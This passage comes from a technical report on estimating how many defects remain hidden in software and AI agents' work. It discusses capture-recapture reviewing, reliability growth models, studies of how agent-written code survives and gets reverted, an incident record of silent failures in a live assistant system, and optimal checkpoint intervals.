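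These results would have given poor estimates of the number of wrong models. The gate caught 9% of the planted defects but none of the 30 natural errors, so the estimate would be 0 / 0.09 = 0. The behavioural checks caught 24% of the planted defects and 16 of the natural errors, so the estimate would be about 65, more than twice the true number. The checks caught a much larger share of the natural errors because half of the natural errors were the operator mistake, which one check could detect.

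### Comparing two reviewers

Another method estimates the number of defects without planting any. Two reviewers examine the same work separately, and someone counts how many defects they both found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. The mathematician George Pólya suggested this method for proofreading in 1975 (Klazar, 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*).

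Suppose one reviewer, Ana, finds 12 defects, and another, Ben, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, so his estimated catch rate is 50%. If he found 50% of all defects and that came to 10, there must be about 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain. With counts this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If Ana and Ben had found 5 defects in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 not yet found.

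The calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to find a defect Ana missed as one she found. This is false if they tend to miss the same defects. Suppose the work contains another 10 defects that both miss because they misread the specification in the same way. Their counts don't change, so the estimate is still 20, but the work contains 30 defects and 14 remain unfound.

The estimate can also be too low when the reviewers share no misunderstanding and work independently. Suppose 10 of 20 defects are easy, with a 90% chance that each reviewer finds them, and 10 are hard, with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 9 easy defects and 1 hard one. They have 8.1 easy defects and 0.1 hard ones in common, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 8.2 = 12.2 defects. Together they have found 11.8 different defects, so the estimate implies that only 0.4 remain, when 8.2 actually do. The estimate is low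 because nearly all the overlap consists of easy defects, so it mostly measures how well the reviewers find those.

| Situation | Total defects | Found by Ana | Found by Ben | Found by both | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, no shared blind spot | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Another 10 defects that neither can see | 30 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
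| Half easy, half hard | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated this problem for documents with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each reviewer had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The median estimate of the total was 29 with no hard defects, 21 when a third of the defects were hard, and 13 when two thirds were. The estimates barely improved with a standard correction for small counts, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result.

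Real reviews show the same tendency. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that had a known number of defects and had been reviewed by professionals at NASA. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. Estimates can also be too high if each reviewer specialises in a different kind of defect, because the reviewers then find fewer defects in common.

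AI reviewers may be especially prone to finding the same problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models assessing cancer research named much the same limitations, whereas human experts generally named different ones. The findings of two similar models would therefore tend to overlap heavily, which lowers the estimate of missed errors even if both models have missed many. Shared mistakes also limit how much voting among several models helps.

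Adding reviewers doesn't reveal defects that all of them miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine rounds in which people or language models screened papers for a literature review. Of the 316 papers that proved relevant, seven were selected in only one round, always a human one. Without the human rounds, nobody would have known that the language models had missed those seven. The study cannot count relevant papers that every round missed.

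## Estimating remaining defects from the failures found so far

Planting defects and comparing reviewers both take extra work, but a software reliability growth model requires only a record of when testers found each defect. If testers find defects less often as testing continues, few are probably left, and how quickly the discovery rate falls gives an estimate of how many.

### Deciding when to stop testing

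Researchers began building these models in the early 1970s, according to Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002). Companies wanted to know how much more testing a program needed and how reliable it would be afterwards. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) applied one model to AT&T's telephone switches, partly to estimate how many people the company would need to handle customers' problems.

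A *failure* here is any incorrect behaviour that reveals a defect. Four of the best-known models differ mainly in their assumptions about the next failure.

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software Reliability Research*, assumed that a program starts with N defects, that each defect causes failures at the same rate φ, and that testers repair a defect as soon as it causes a failure. After i repairs, the program fails at a rate of φ × (N − i), so each repair lowers the rate by φ.

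Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, described a similar process using averages. Let a be the expected total number of defects and m(t) the expected number found by time t. Testers find the remaining defects at a rate b per defect:

m′(t) = b × (a − m(t))

With no defects found at the start, the solution is m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)). This is the continuous-time version of the earlier bookkeeping model, with no new defects entering.

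*S-Shaped Reliability Growth Modeling for Software Error Detection* (Yamada, Ohba and Osaki, 1983) presents a delayed S-shaped model, which allows for the time testers need to trace a failure to its cause. Testers find defects slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, so the curve of the cumulative total is S-shaped.

*A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement* (Musa and Okumoto, 1984) drops the assumption that a program has a fixed total number of defects. In this model, each failure and repair lowers the expected failure rate by the same percentage, so early repairs lower it more than late ones. This makes sense if users run some parts of a program much more often than others, because defects in those parts show up first.

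| Model | Expected defects found by time t | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | N(1 − e^(−φt)) | φ(N − i) after i repairs |
| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | abe^(−bt) |
| Delayed S-shaped | a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)) | ab²te^(−bt) |
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt) | λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt) |

In the last row, λ₀ is the failure rate at the start and θ sets how much each repair lowers it.

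### Seven defects left after 40 hours

Suppose a program starts with 50 defects and b is 0.05 per hour. The Goel-Okumoto model then gives the following after 40 hours of testing:

- Found: 50 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 43.2
- Remaining: 50 × e^(−2) = 6.8
- Failure rate: 0.05 × 6.8 = 0.34 per hour, or one failure every three hours

The number of remaining defects halves about every 14 hours of testing. After 78 hours, an average of one remains, and the chance that none remain is only 37%. For a 95% chance that the program has no defects left, the team would have to test for about 138 hours.

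In practice the team doesn't know a or b and has to estimate them from the slowdown. A simple way is to compare the two halves of the test period. In the example, testers find about 32 defects in the first 20 hours and 11 or 12 in the next 20. If the second half yields a fraction r of what the first half did, the estimated total is

a = (found in the first half) / (1 − r)

With 32 and 11 discoveries, the estimate is 49 defects, of which 6 remain. With 28 and 15, the estimate is 60, of which 17 remain. The testers have found 43 defects in both cases, and the difference in how the discoveries are split could easily be due to chance.

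If the second half yields as many defects as the first, the formula gives no finite answer. More sophisticated methods have the same problem. *Software models*, a paper on estimating the Jelinski-Moranda model, reports that maximum likelihood, the standard method, often gives misleading estimates of the number of defects and sometimes gives an infinite one.

### One failure record, several answers

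*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) tested these models on four releases of software at Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed them to run continuously. Wood rescaled the data to protect confidential figures. On the new scale, testers found 100 defects in the first release over 10,000 hours of computer time, and customers and staff found another 34 in the year after it was released.

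Wood fitted the models to the weekly totals from the 20 weeks of testing. The table shows how many more defects each model predicted. It includes two other models that, like Goel-Okumoto, assume a finite total.

| Model | Predicted total | Predicted still to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 102 | 2 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 133 | 33 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 160 | 60 |
| Yamada exponential | 213 | 113 |
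| Pareto | 462 | 362 |

The Musa-Okumoto model does not predict a final total number of failures, so Wood counted the failures it predicted up to the point when, according to the Goel-Okumoto model, 90% of the remaining defects would have been found. By that point, the Goel-Okumoto model predicts about 30 more failures and the Musa-Okumoto model about 60.

Yet the two curves fit the past data almost equally well. Both typically miss the weekly totals by about 3 defects, so the test record gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The delayed S-shaped curve fits less well. It implies that testers had found about 9 defects by the end of the second week, when they had actually found 24.

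The Goel-Okumoto model's prediction of 33 remaining defects was close to the actual 34, but a prediction made earlier in testing would have been much too low. After ten weeks, when testers had found 75 defects, the model put the total at 98, so it predicted 23 more instead of 59. Wood found that estimates usually didn't stabilize until about 60% of the way through testing. Even then, the 90% confidence intervals were often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining defects.

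*Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (Can, Khmaladze and Laeven, 2026) reports a similar disagreement for a record of 129 software failures on a workstation over 75 days. The Jelinski-Moranda model estimated 129.8 defects in total, which leaves about one undiscovered. A model by Littlewood estimated 144.2, which leaves about 15. Littlewood assumed that some defects cause failures sooner than others, so the defects left after testing tend to be harder to find.

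In this case, the Littlewood model fit the past failures better than Jelinski-Moranda. All three tests of fit rejected Jelinski-Moranda, while only one rejected Littlewood. More testing would also distinguish the models quickly, because the average wait for the next failure is about 20 days under the fitted Jelinski-Moranda model and about 5 days under the fitted Littlewood model.

### Assumptions that an agent's run breaks

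The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models assume that all defects are present when testing starts. Tandem's developers departed from this assumption by adding code during testing. An agent departs from it much further, because almost every step adds something that could be wrong.

They also assume that **repairs add no defects**. Wood writes that repairs did add some, and that tests were less likely to find them because testers checked repaired code less thoroughly than the original. Patel and colleagues' self-review test showed the same problem in agents.

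To predict failures after release, a team must also assume that **users will run the software much as testers did**. Tandem's customers ran configurations that its testers could not easily reproduce, such as very large systems running for months. An agent that tests only what its instructions mention will likewise leave defects that appear only in use.

The last assumption is **equal detectability**, which the checks on the factory models clearly violated. If testers find the easy defects first, discoveries slow down before the hard ones begin to appear, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low when two reviewers both find mostly easy defects.

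Growth models therefore suit testing an agent's finished work better than monitoring a run in progress, because the pool of defects is nearly constant once the agent stops writing. The other three assumptions can still fail, but they also fail for human-written software.

The unit of time also matters. Wood's estimates were stable when he measured testing in hours of computer time, but not when he used calendar time. For the fourth release, the calendar-based model produced no estimate until week 15, when it predicted 457 total defects. By week 19, its estimate had fallen to 85. The model based on computer time predicted 52. Calendar time includes days when nobody tests. An agent's step count has the same flaw if many steps involve no checking, so the number of checks or the computer time spent on them would be a better measure.

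### When new defects keep arriving

Suppose new defects enter at a constant rate of e per hour. If H(t) is the number of hidden defects and testers find them at the same rate b as before, the equation becomes

H′(t) = e − b × H(t)

and its solution is

H(t) = e/b + (H₀ − e/b) × e^(−bt)

where H₀ is the number at the start. The second term dies away, so the stock settles at e/b, the continuous version of the earlier e/d. It reaches zero only if no new defects enter.

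The next table uses the earlier program with 50 defects and b = 0.05, but the program now gains 0.2 new defects an hour. The last column shows what someone would conclude by comparing the two halves of the test period and assuming a fixed pool of defects.

| Hours of testing | Remaining, no new defects | Remaining, 0.2 new per hour | Estimate of remaining, assuming a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
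| 40 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 12 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 217 |

The estimate is fairly good at first because most discoveries come from the original 50 defects. Later, testers find 0.2 defects an hour indefinitely. The estimate assumes a fixed pool of defects, which could sustain that rate only if the pool were very large, so the estimate rises to 217 when only 4 defects remain.

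Remaining defects are harder to estimate when an agent starts with an empty file. Its work contains no defects at first, so the discovery rate rises from zero towards e. On average, the second half of the record contains more discoveries than the first, so the calculation gives no finite total.

Wood used a method that allows for one large addition of code during testing. It rescales the discovery times to what they would have been if the new code had been there from the beginning. This worked well for Tandem's second and third releases taken together, predicting 33 remaining defects when 28 appeared in the first year. An agent adds work continually, so estimating its remaining defects would require a model that includes the rate at which new defects enter. Even then, if the number of undetected defects has levelled off, it can't be estimated from the discovery record alone, because defects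 are being found as fast as they enter.

### What a quiet period means

The discovery rate is the number of hidden defects multiplied by b, so it can fall because fewer defects remain or because the checks have become weaker. In the worked example, it falls from 2.5 an hour at the start to 0.34 after 40 hours. A second program that starts with 500 defects and much weaker checks (b = 0.005) can produce the same average discovery record if b gradually falls to 0.00074 as testers lose interest or repeat old tests.

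| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Defects at the start | 50 | 500 |
| b at the start | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| b after 40 hours | 0.05 | 0.00074 |
| Found in 40 hours | 43 | 43 |
| Failure rate after 40 hours | 0.34 per hour | 0.34 per hour |
| Remaining | 7 | 457 |

A growth model that assumes a constant b would give the same estimate, 7, for both programs. To tell them apart, the team needs separate evidence about the checks. It could plant some defects late in the test period and see whether the checks still find them, although planted defects may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

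Tandem had a quiet period of this kind after its second release. Wood's model predicted 64 remaining defects, but only 8 appeared in the first year. Very few customers used that release, so the low number is weak evidence of its quality. People probably also found some of its defects while working on the third release, which was very similar, and Tandem recorded each defect against the release in which it was found.

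The same ambiguity arises when an agent reports no problems for 200 steps, because it may have done every step well or it may have stopped running the tests. The log can show how many checks the agent ran, but not whether those checks could have revealed the defects present.

### Models fitted to agents and machine-learning services

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) brings the Goel-Okumoto formula into the study of agents. Its software, TraceToChain, sorts the steps in an agent's log into a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. It then counts how often the agent moves from each state to every other, and how often a run ends in success or failure from each state. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state. The model can be used to calculate the chance that a run has succeeded by a given step.

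The Goel-Okumoto formula appears in the simplest version, with a single working state. Let μ be the chance of finishing successfully at each step and ε the chance of failing for good. The chance of success by step d is

R(d) = μ/(μ + ε) × (1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d)

If both chances are small and failure is much rarer than success, this is close to 1 − e^(−μd), which is the Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 1. For example, with μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, both formulas give about 63% after 100 steps.

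The 63% is the chance that the run has ended in success by then, not the share of its defects that the agent has found. The formulas match because both describe waiting for an event that is equally likely at every moment. In Goel and Okumoto's model the event is the discovery of a defect, and in the Markov chain it is the successful end of a run. A run that ends with hidden defects counts as a success if the grader accepts it, so R(d) doesn't estimate how many defects remain.

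The paper tests its method on artificial logs, using 400 runs generated from a known Markov chain for each of seven agent designs. For each design, a new chain fitted to half of the runs predicted the success curve of the other half to within 5.3 percentage points. This shows that the software can recover a Markov chain when the logs come from one. The paper leaves tests on real logs from the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work.

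Real agents may not behave like a simple Markov chain, since earlier errors can affect much later steps. TraceToChain includes a check for this. In 15 artificial collections of runs where the next step depended on the previous two states, a test based on the timing of successes detected no problem in any of them, but a test of whether a longer memory explained the steps better rejected the simple chain in all 15. As with Tandem's failure record, a curve can fit well even when its assumptions are false.

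Yim (2025) argues in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* that growth models are a poor fit for outages of machine-learning services that run on billions of devices, because developers update such services daily or weekly, which adds new defects while removing old ones. The tests and other checks also change, so the detection rate isn't constant either.

Yim's data are not a direct test of the growth models. He fitted 56 standard statistical distributions to the cumulative outage counts and concluded that one parameter is too few, since defects arrive and disappear at separate rates. The Goel-Okumoto model already has two parameters, but it is weak here because neither is the rate at which defects arrive.

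Yim then stopped estimating defects and instead used past monthly outage counts to forecast future ones. Over six years, the average error of TimesFM, a model pretrained on many kinds of time series, was only 1.3% smaller than that of a six-month moving average. In the last two years, when the counts varied less, the moving average did better. Such forecasts can help a company plan its staffing, but they don't measure how many defects remain that could cause outages. Some outages also come from operational problems rather than software defects.

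Neither paper fits a growth model to the defects left in an agent's work, and there may be no published study that does. Such a study would have to record when each defect entered the work, when each check ran and what it found, and then follow the finished work long enough to count the defects the checks missed.

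## How long defects stay hidden in AI-written code and in a live agent system

Growth models use data on when testers found defects. Measuring latency also requires knowing when each defect entered the work, which is harder to establish. Open-source software is the best public source for these dates because its version history records who changed each line and when.

### Dating the start and the end of a defect

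One way to measure how long a defect stayed hidden is to trace it back from its fix. The standard procedure, called SZZ after its inventors' initials, looks for commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages mention fixing a bug. It then finds the earlier commit that last touched the lines the fix changed. That earlier commit is treated as the origin of the defect, and the time between the two commits as its lifetime.

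Errors occur in both steps of SZZ, which identifies bug-fix commits and then traces the lines they changed back to the commits that introduced them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects error rates from earlier research. In one widely cited study, 36% of the commits labeled as bug fixes by keyword were not bug fixes. The usual tool for looking up a line's history finds the commit that introduced a piece of code in only 75% to 91% of cases. SZZ is also less reliable when the defect is missing code, because there is no faulty line to trace.

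Researchers can also track issues forwards in time. A static analysis program, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the code, flags an issue when it first appears, and researchers later check whether it is still there. This method finds only the patterns that the program can detect. For running systems, researchers can read incident reports, in which people reconstruct when a failure began, but these cover only failures that someone noticed and wrote up.

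Version histories don't show the shortest-lived defects, which are fixed before they are committed. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined session transcripts from a codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 cases where the model generated code, it introduced an error that it corrected before any commit. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the code being tested. In the other three cases, the model had changed the code correctly but not updated the tests.

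Measurements of latency can also start at the wrong moment. Latency runs from a defect's entry to its discovery, but bug trackers mostly record the time from the report to the fix, which can be far shorter. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites one study in which developers of JavaScript packages took an average of 11 days to fix a reported vulnerability, and another in which 26.4% of vulnerabilities still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. By contrast, GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that vulnerabilities go undetected for about four years. GitHub says this is probably too long, because it counted from the oldest version that might have been affected.

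*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) provides a baseline for human-written code. It used SZZ to trace 549 patched Android vulnerabilities, and its estimates of their average lifetime range from 883 to 1,350 days. These figures run from entry to patch, so they include repair time. Ordinary bugs probably surface sooner, because normal use can expose them. The human-made defects in Foresight-SWE, for example, lasted a median of 88 days.

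### Defects that nobody has found yet

Both human baselines include only defects that someone eventually fixed, which makes latencies look shorter than they are. Suppose ten defects enter a program on the same day and a team looks for them for 100 days. It finds five, after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75 days, so their average latency is 30 days. The other five have been hidden for 100 days, so even if the team found them all the next day, the average for all ten would be more than 65 days.

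Survival analysis treats the five remaining defects as unfinished observations, or *right-censored* ones. Their latencies are unknown but longer than 100 days. If every defect has the same constant chance of discovery per day, the best estimate of the mean latency is the total time that all ten spent hidden, divided by the number of discoveries:

(150 + 500) / 5 = 130 days

That is more than four times the average for the discovered defects. Estimating the median doesn't require assuming a constant discovery rate. Half the defects had been found by day 75, so the median latency is about 75 days. When defects enter on different dates, a Kaplan-Meier curve gives the equivalent estimate. At each discovery, the calculation includes only the defects that were still hidden and under observation.

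Survival analysis can account for unfinished cases only if the researchers know that those cases exist. They can list every line in a program and see which ones nobody has changed, but they can't list every defect. If they find defects by tracing back from fixes, the undiscovered ones are missing from the data, and survival analysis can't account for them without an assumption about how many there are.

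Comparisons between AI and human code are especially vulnerable to this problem because the AI code is often newer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) applied SZZ to pull requests (proposed changes that a project can review and merge). Pull requests by agents were slightly less likely than those by humans to contain a commit that introduced a bug. The paper also found that such commits declined over time, and suggests that better models and more experienced reviewers may explain the decline. It could also occur because people have had less time to find the bugs in recent code.

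### What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to follow individual issues. The researchers ran static analysis before and after 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 repositories, then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version. Of 464,900 issues, 105,364 (22.7%) were. Most of the issues the assistants introduced (89.3%) were minor "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it.

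Older issues were about as likely to remain as newer ones.

| Time since the issue entered | Issues | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

A constant removal rate doesn't fit these figures. Even if we treat every issue in the youngest group as three months old, a constant rate would leave only about 1% after nine months. Most issues seem to disappear quickly and the rest seem to stay indefinitely. The groups come from different commits, though, so differences between projects could hide a slow decline.

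Liu and colleagues' individual cases vary just as much. Developers fixed an overly broad error handler in ArchiveBox within hours. In Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, Devin's code used a variable that did not exist, and the fix came 42 days later. Devin added a network request with no time limit to another project in December 2024, and it was still there when the researchers checked in 2026.

Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if its file was deleted or rewritten, even if nobody had noticed the issue. They also searched commits on every branch, so some issues may never have reached the main version of the code. Developers may know about an issue that remains and not care, so it isn't necessarily hidden. The study has no human comparison group.

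*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared agent-written code with human-written code. It followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until someone changed the line or 2025 ended. It then divided the rate at which agent-written lines changed by the rate for human-written lines in the same repository. This *hazard ratio* was 0.83, so agent-written lines changed more slowly. The difference came mainly from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Devin's ratio was 0.95, not significantly different from 1.

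The lines that changed did so after a median of 40 days, but most lines still had not changed when observation ended, after a median of 218 days. An estimate based only on the changed lines would wrongly suggest that code lasts about six weeks.

The result also depends on the weighting. The 0.83 figure weights every pull request equally. If every line counts equally instead, a few enormous pull requests dominate and the difference is no longer significant. A changed line also doesn't necessarily indicate a defect, because developers edit working code to add features. Of the changes to agent code, 35.6% looked like bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code.

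The main unfavourable evidence comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and labeled the purpose of each later change. It found no significant difference between agent and human code in how long lines survived (hazard ratio 1.11), after accounting for how long each line had been under observation and comparing code within the same repository. Without those adjustments, 75.8% of agent lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines.

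Agent-written lines, however, had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, than human-written lines. After 180 days, these changes had affected 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The gap opened soon after the code was merged and then stayed about the same size.

A higher rate of bug fixing could mean that agents introduce more defects or that people find agents' defects sooner, and Xia and Miller's result doesn't show which. Faster discovery seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because they also found that agent code tended to need more maintenance relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This suggests that reviewers in other projects were stopping some defects, although the finding is only a correlation across projects.

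Findings about defects in AI-written code also depend on how researchers label code changes. In *From Observation to Explanation*, a summary of his doctoral research, Rahman (2026) reported that 49.1% of changes to code written by Devin, an autonomous agent, were corrective, compared with 37.9% for human code. He inferred that such agents write plausible code with defects that surface after merging. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, he and his colleagues checked several labeling methods against 618 human labels. Language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. The reasons developers changed Devin's code differed from the reasons they changed human code only when the keyword rules were used. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data, the result for bug fixes also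 depended on the labeling method.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are a clearer sign that something went wrong. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five agents and by people over the 90 days after merging. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin, against 11.5% for people. Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses cases where developers rewrote the code without mentioning a revert, and it may include reverts of other changes to the same file.

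*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted reverts per commit instead, using an archive of more than 180 million repositories. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. In the comparison for another agent, OpenHands, they reverted 1.4% of the agent's commits and 1.0% of human commits. These rates are much lower than Kraishan's because one pull request can contain many commits and the two studies used different methods to detect reverts.

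For each human bug fix, Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had written these commits only a third as often as expected from its share of all commits. They call this their weakest evidence, because the archive was missing 15% to 46% of recent commits and often didn't contain the actual previous commit.

| Measure | Agents | People | What it counts |
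|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% | Any edit, including new features |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Defects that someone found and fixed, if the labels are right |
| Pull requests with a revert within 90 days, Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% | Openly labeled reverts in the most-changed file |
| Pull requests with a revert within 90 days, Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% | The same |
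| Commits reverted, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | Changes that someone noticed and undid |
| Commits reverted, OpenHands | 1.4% | 1.0% | The same |

None of these metrics measures how long a defect stays hidden, and an unnoticed defect improves an agent's score on all of them. The studies give good reason to doubt that agent code is generally disposable, but they can't show that it contains fewer hidden defects. Many of the pull requests date from the first half of 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

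### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

An incident record can come closer to measuring latency because investigators try to establish when each failure began. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run continuously on a Mac since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and writing an evening digest, and sends the results through messaging apps to Wu, who designed, owns and operates it with help from Claude. The assistant itself uses other language models.

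The record covers 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2. Each reached the live system, continued for some time while every automated indicator showed normal operation, and led to a full written investigation. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

In the shortest case, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. When that file contained any text, the surrounding software instructed the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that acknowledgment from outgoing messages. The owner's messages got no visible reply for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

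Another failure produced a convincing false report. A malformed character caused a request to a language model to fail. The program handling the request printed the error message where the next program expected data, so the message ended up in a collection of notes. A second model, assigned to find patterns in the notes, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. Sending error messages to a separate channel would have prevented the false report and required changing only a few characters.

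The longest failure was in the backups to an external drive. The operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before they found that macOS was denying the scheduled job access to the drive. It was also denying some of the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results that the operators read as normal. Wu counts this as 60 days of silence but elsewhere calls it a 60-day investigation. The operators must have spent at least part of that time on diagnosis, already knowing something was wrong, so the latency, as this report uses the term, must have been shorter than 60 days.

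People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing message. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, but these found almost none of the incidents. That is largely because of how Wu chose the cases, since a problem that a test caught immediately would not have become a silent incident.

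The same selection affects Wu's review of the checks. Wu judged that the existing audit could have fully caught none of the first 15 incidents beforehand and could have given a partial warning of two. For 12 of them, the audit had no check for that kind of problem. Wu also judged that the checks added after each incident would at least partly prevent a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. The score of 0 out of 15 is not a catch rate, because an audit that had caught another 50 problems early would have the same score. But the contrast between 0 and 13 suggests, as the factory models did, that checks catch known mistakes far better than new ones.

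For months, the audit program recorded passes for 67 checks without running their code. It looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but these checks had theirs in a differently named field, so the program ran an empty instruction instead. The operators noticed only when they deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check didn't raise an alarm.

According to Wu, how long a failure stayed hidden depended on where it was, not on how complicated the code was. Ordinary coding bugs surfaced quickly because a test or the next run exposed them. The failures that lasted for weeks were in untested connections between simple parts that each worked correctly, such as a job that was ready to run but nobody had added to the schedule.

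The record is valuable for its detail, but its numbers apply to one system with one owner, who may read its output more carefully than most people would. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent coders, and Claude also helped write the investigations and drafted the paper. The 70% figure is a rough estimate. The record omits failures that were still undetected when the study ended, so the longest latencies may be much longer than any recorded.

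### One discovery rate for very different defects

The bookkeeping model and the Goel-Okumoto model each use a single discovery rate for all defects, d in the first and b in the second. The evidence from code and from Wu's system suggests that some defects have a high rate and others a very low one.

Suppose one new defect enters a system every day. Nine in ten are ordinary bugs that stay hidden for an average of 1 day, and one in ten is a fault between components that stays hidden for an average of 60 days. The overall average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 days, so by Little's law an average of 6.9 defects are hidden at any time. On average, six of these are faults between components, which make up only a tenth of new defects.

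Suppose the team follows 100 new defects for 30 days each. On average, it finds all 90 fast ones and about 4 of the 10 slow ones. The discovered defects have an average latency of only 1.5 days. If the team somehow knew that 6 defects were still hidden and treated them as unfinished observations, but assumed that all defects are discovered at the same rate, it would estimate an average of 3.5 days. This is half the true average, because 30 days of observation provide little information about defects that last for months.

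The next table shows how many hidden defects each estimate implies. In the last column, the system stops acquiring new defects but the team keeps looking for old ones.

| Model | Mean latency | Hidden defects while new ones arrive | Hidden 30 days after the last one enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two discovery rates (the truth) | 6.9 days | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| One rate, with the correct mean | 6.9 days | 6.9 | 0.09 |
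| One rate, found and unfound defects | 3.5 days | 3.5 | Less than 0.01 |
| One rate, discovered defects only | 1.5 days | 1.5 | Less than 0.01 |

Even with the correct mean latency, the single-rate model's estimate of how many defects remain after a month of further checking is off by a factor of 40, because nearly all the remaining defects are the slow kind. If the checks could never find the slow kind, the average latency would be infinite, and the system would gain one permanent hidden defect every ten days for as long as the work continued.

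## Checking at intervals and rolling back

Some defects could stay hidden for weeks in ordinary use, so an agent can stop at intervals, have its work checked and, if something is wrong, return to the last state that passed, which is called a *rollback*. Frequent checks take time, but rare ones leave more work to redo after an error. Supercomputer engineers worked out the best compromise long ago, first for crashes and later for errors that nobody notices at the time.

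### Saving work in case of a crash

A program that runs for days loses everything in a crash unless it has saved its state. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young (1974) complained that computer centres chose the time between saves by rules of thumb with no real justification, and derived a better rule.

Suppose a save takes time C, crashes happen once every M hours on average, and the program saves after every T hours of work. Saving adds C/T to the running time. A crash destroys half an interval of work on average, so redoing lost work adds T/(2M). The total overhead is

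C/T + T/(2M)

It is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

Young applied this to an IBM 360/50 that took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.7 hours on average. The best interval between saves was about 21 minutes, which gave an overhead of 2.4%. Saving every 5 minutes would have raised the overhead to 5.3%, and saving every 2 hours would have raised it to 7%. Young treated failures as random, although he noted that in practice they often come in groups because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause.

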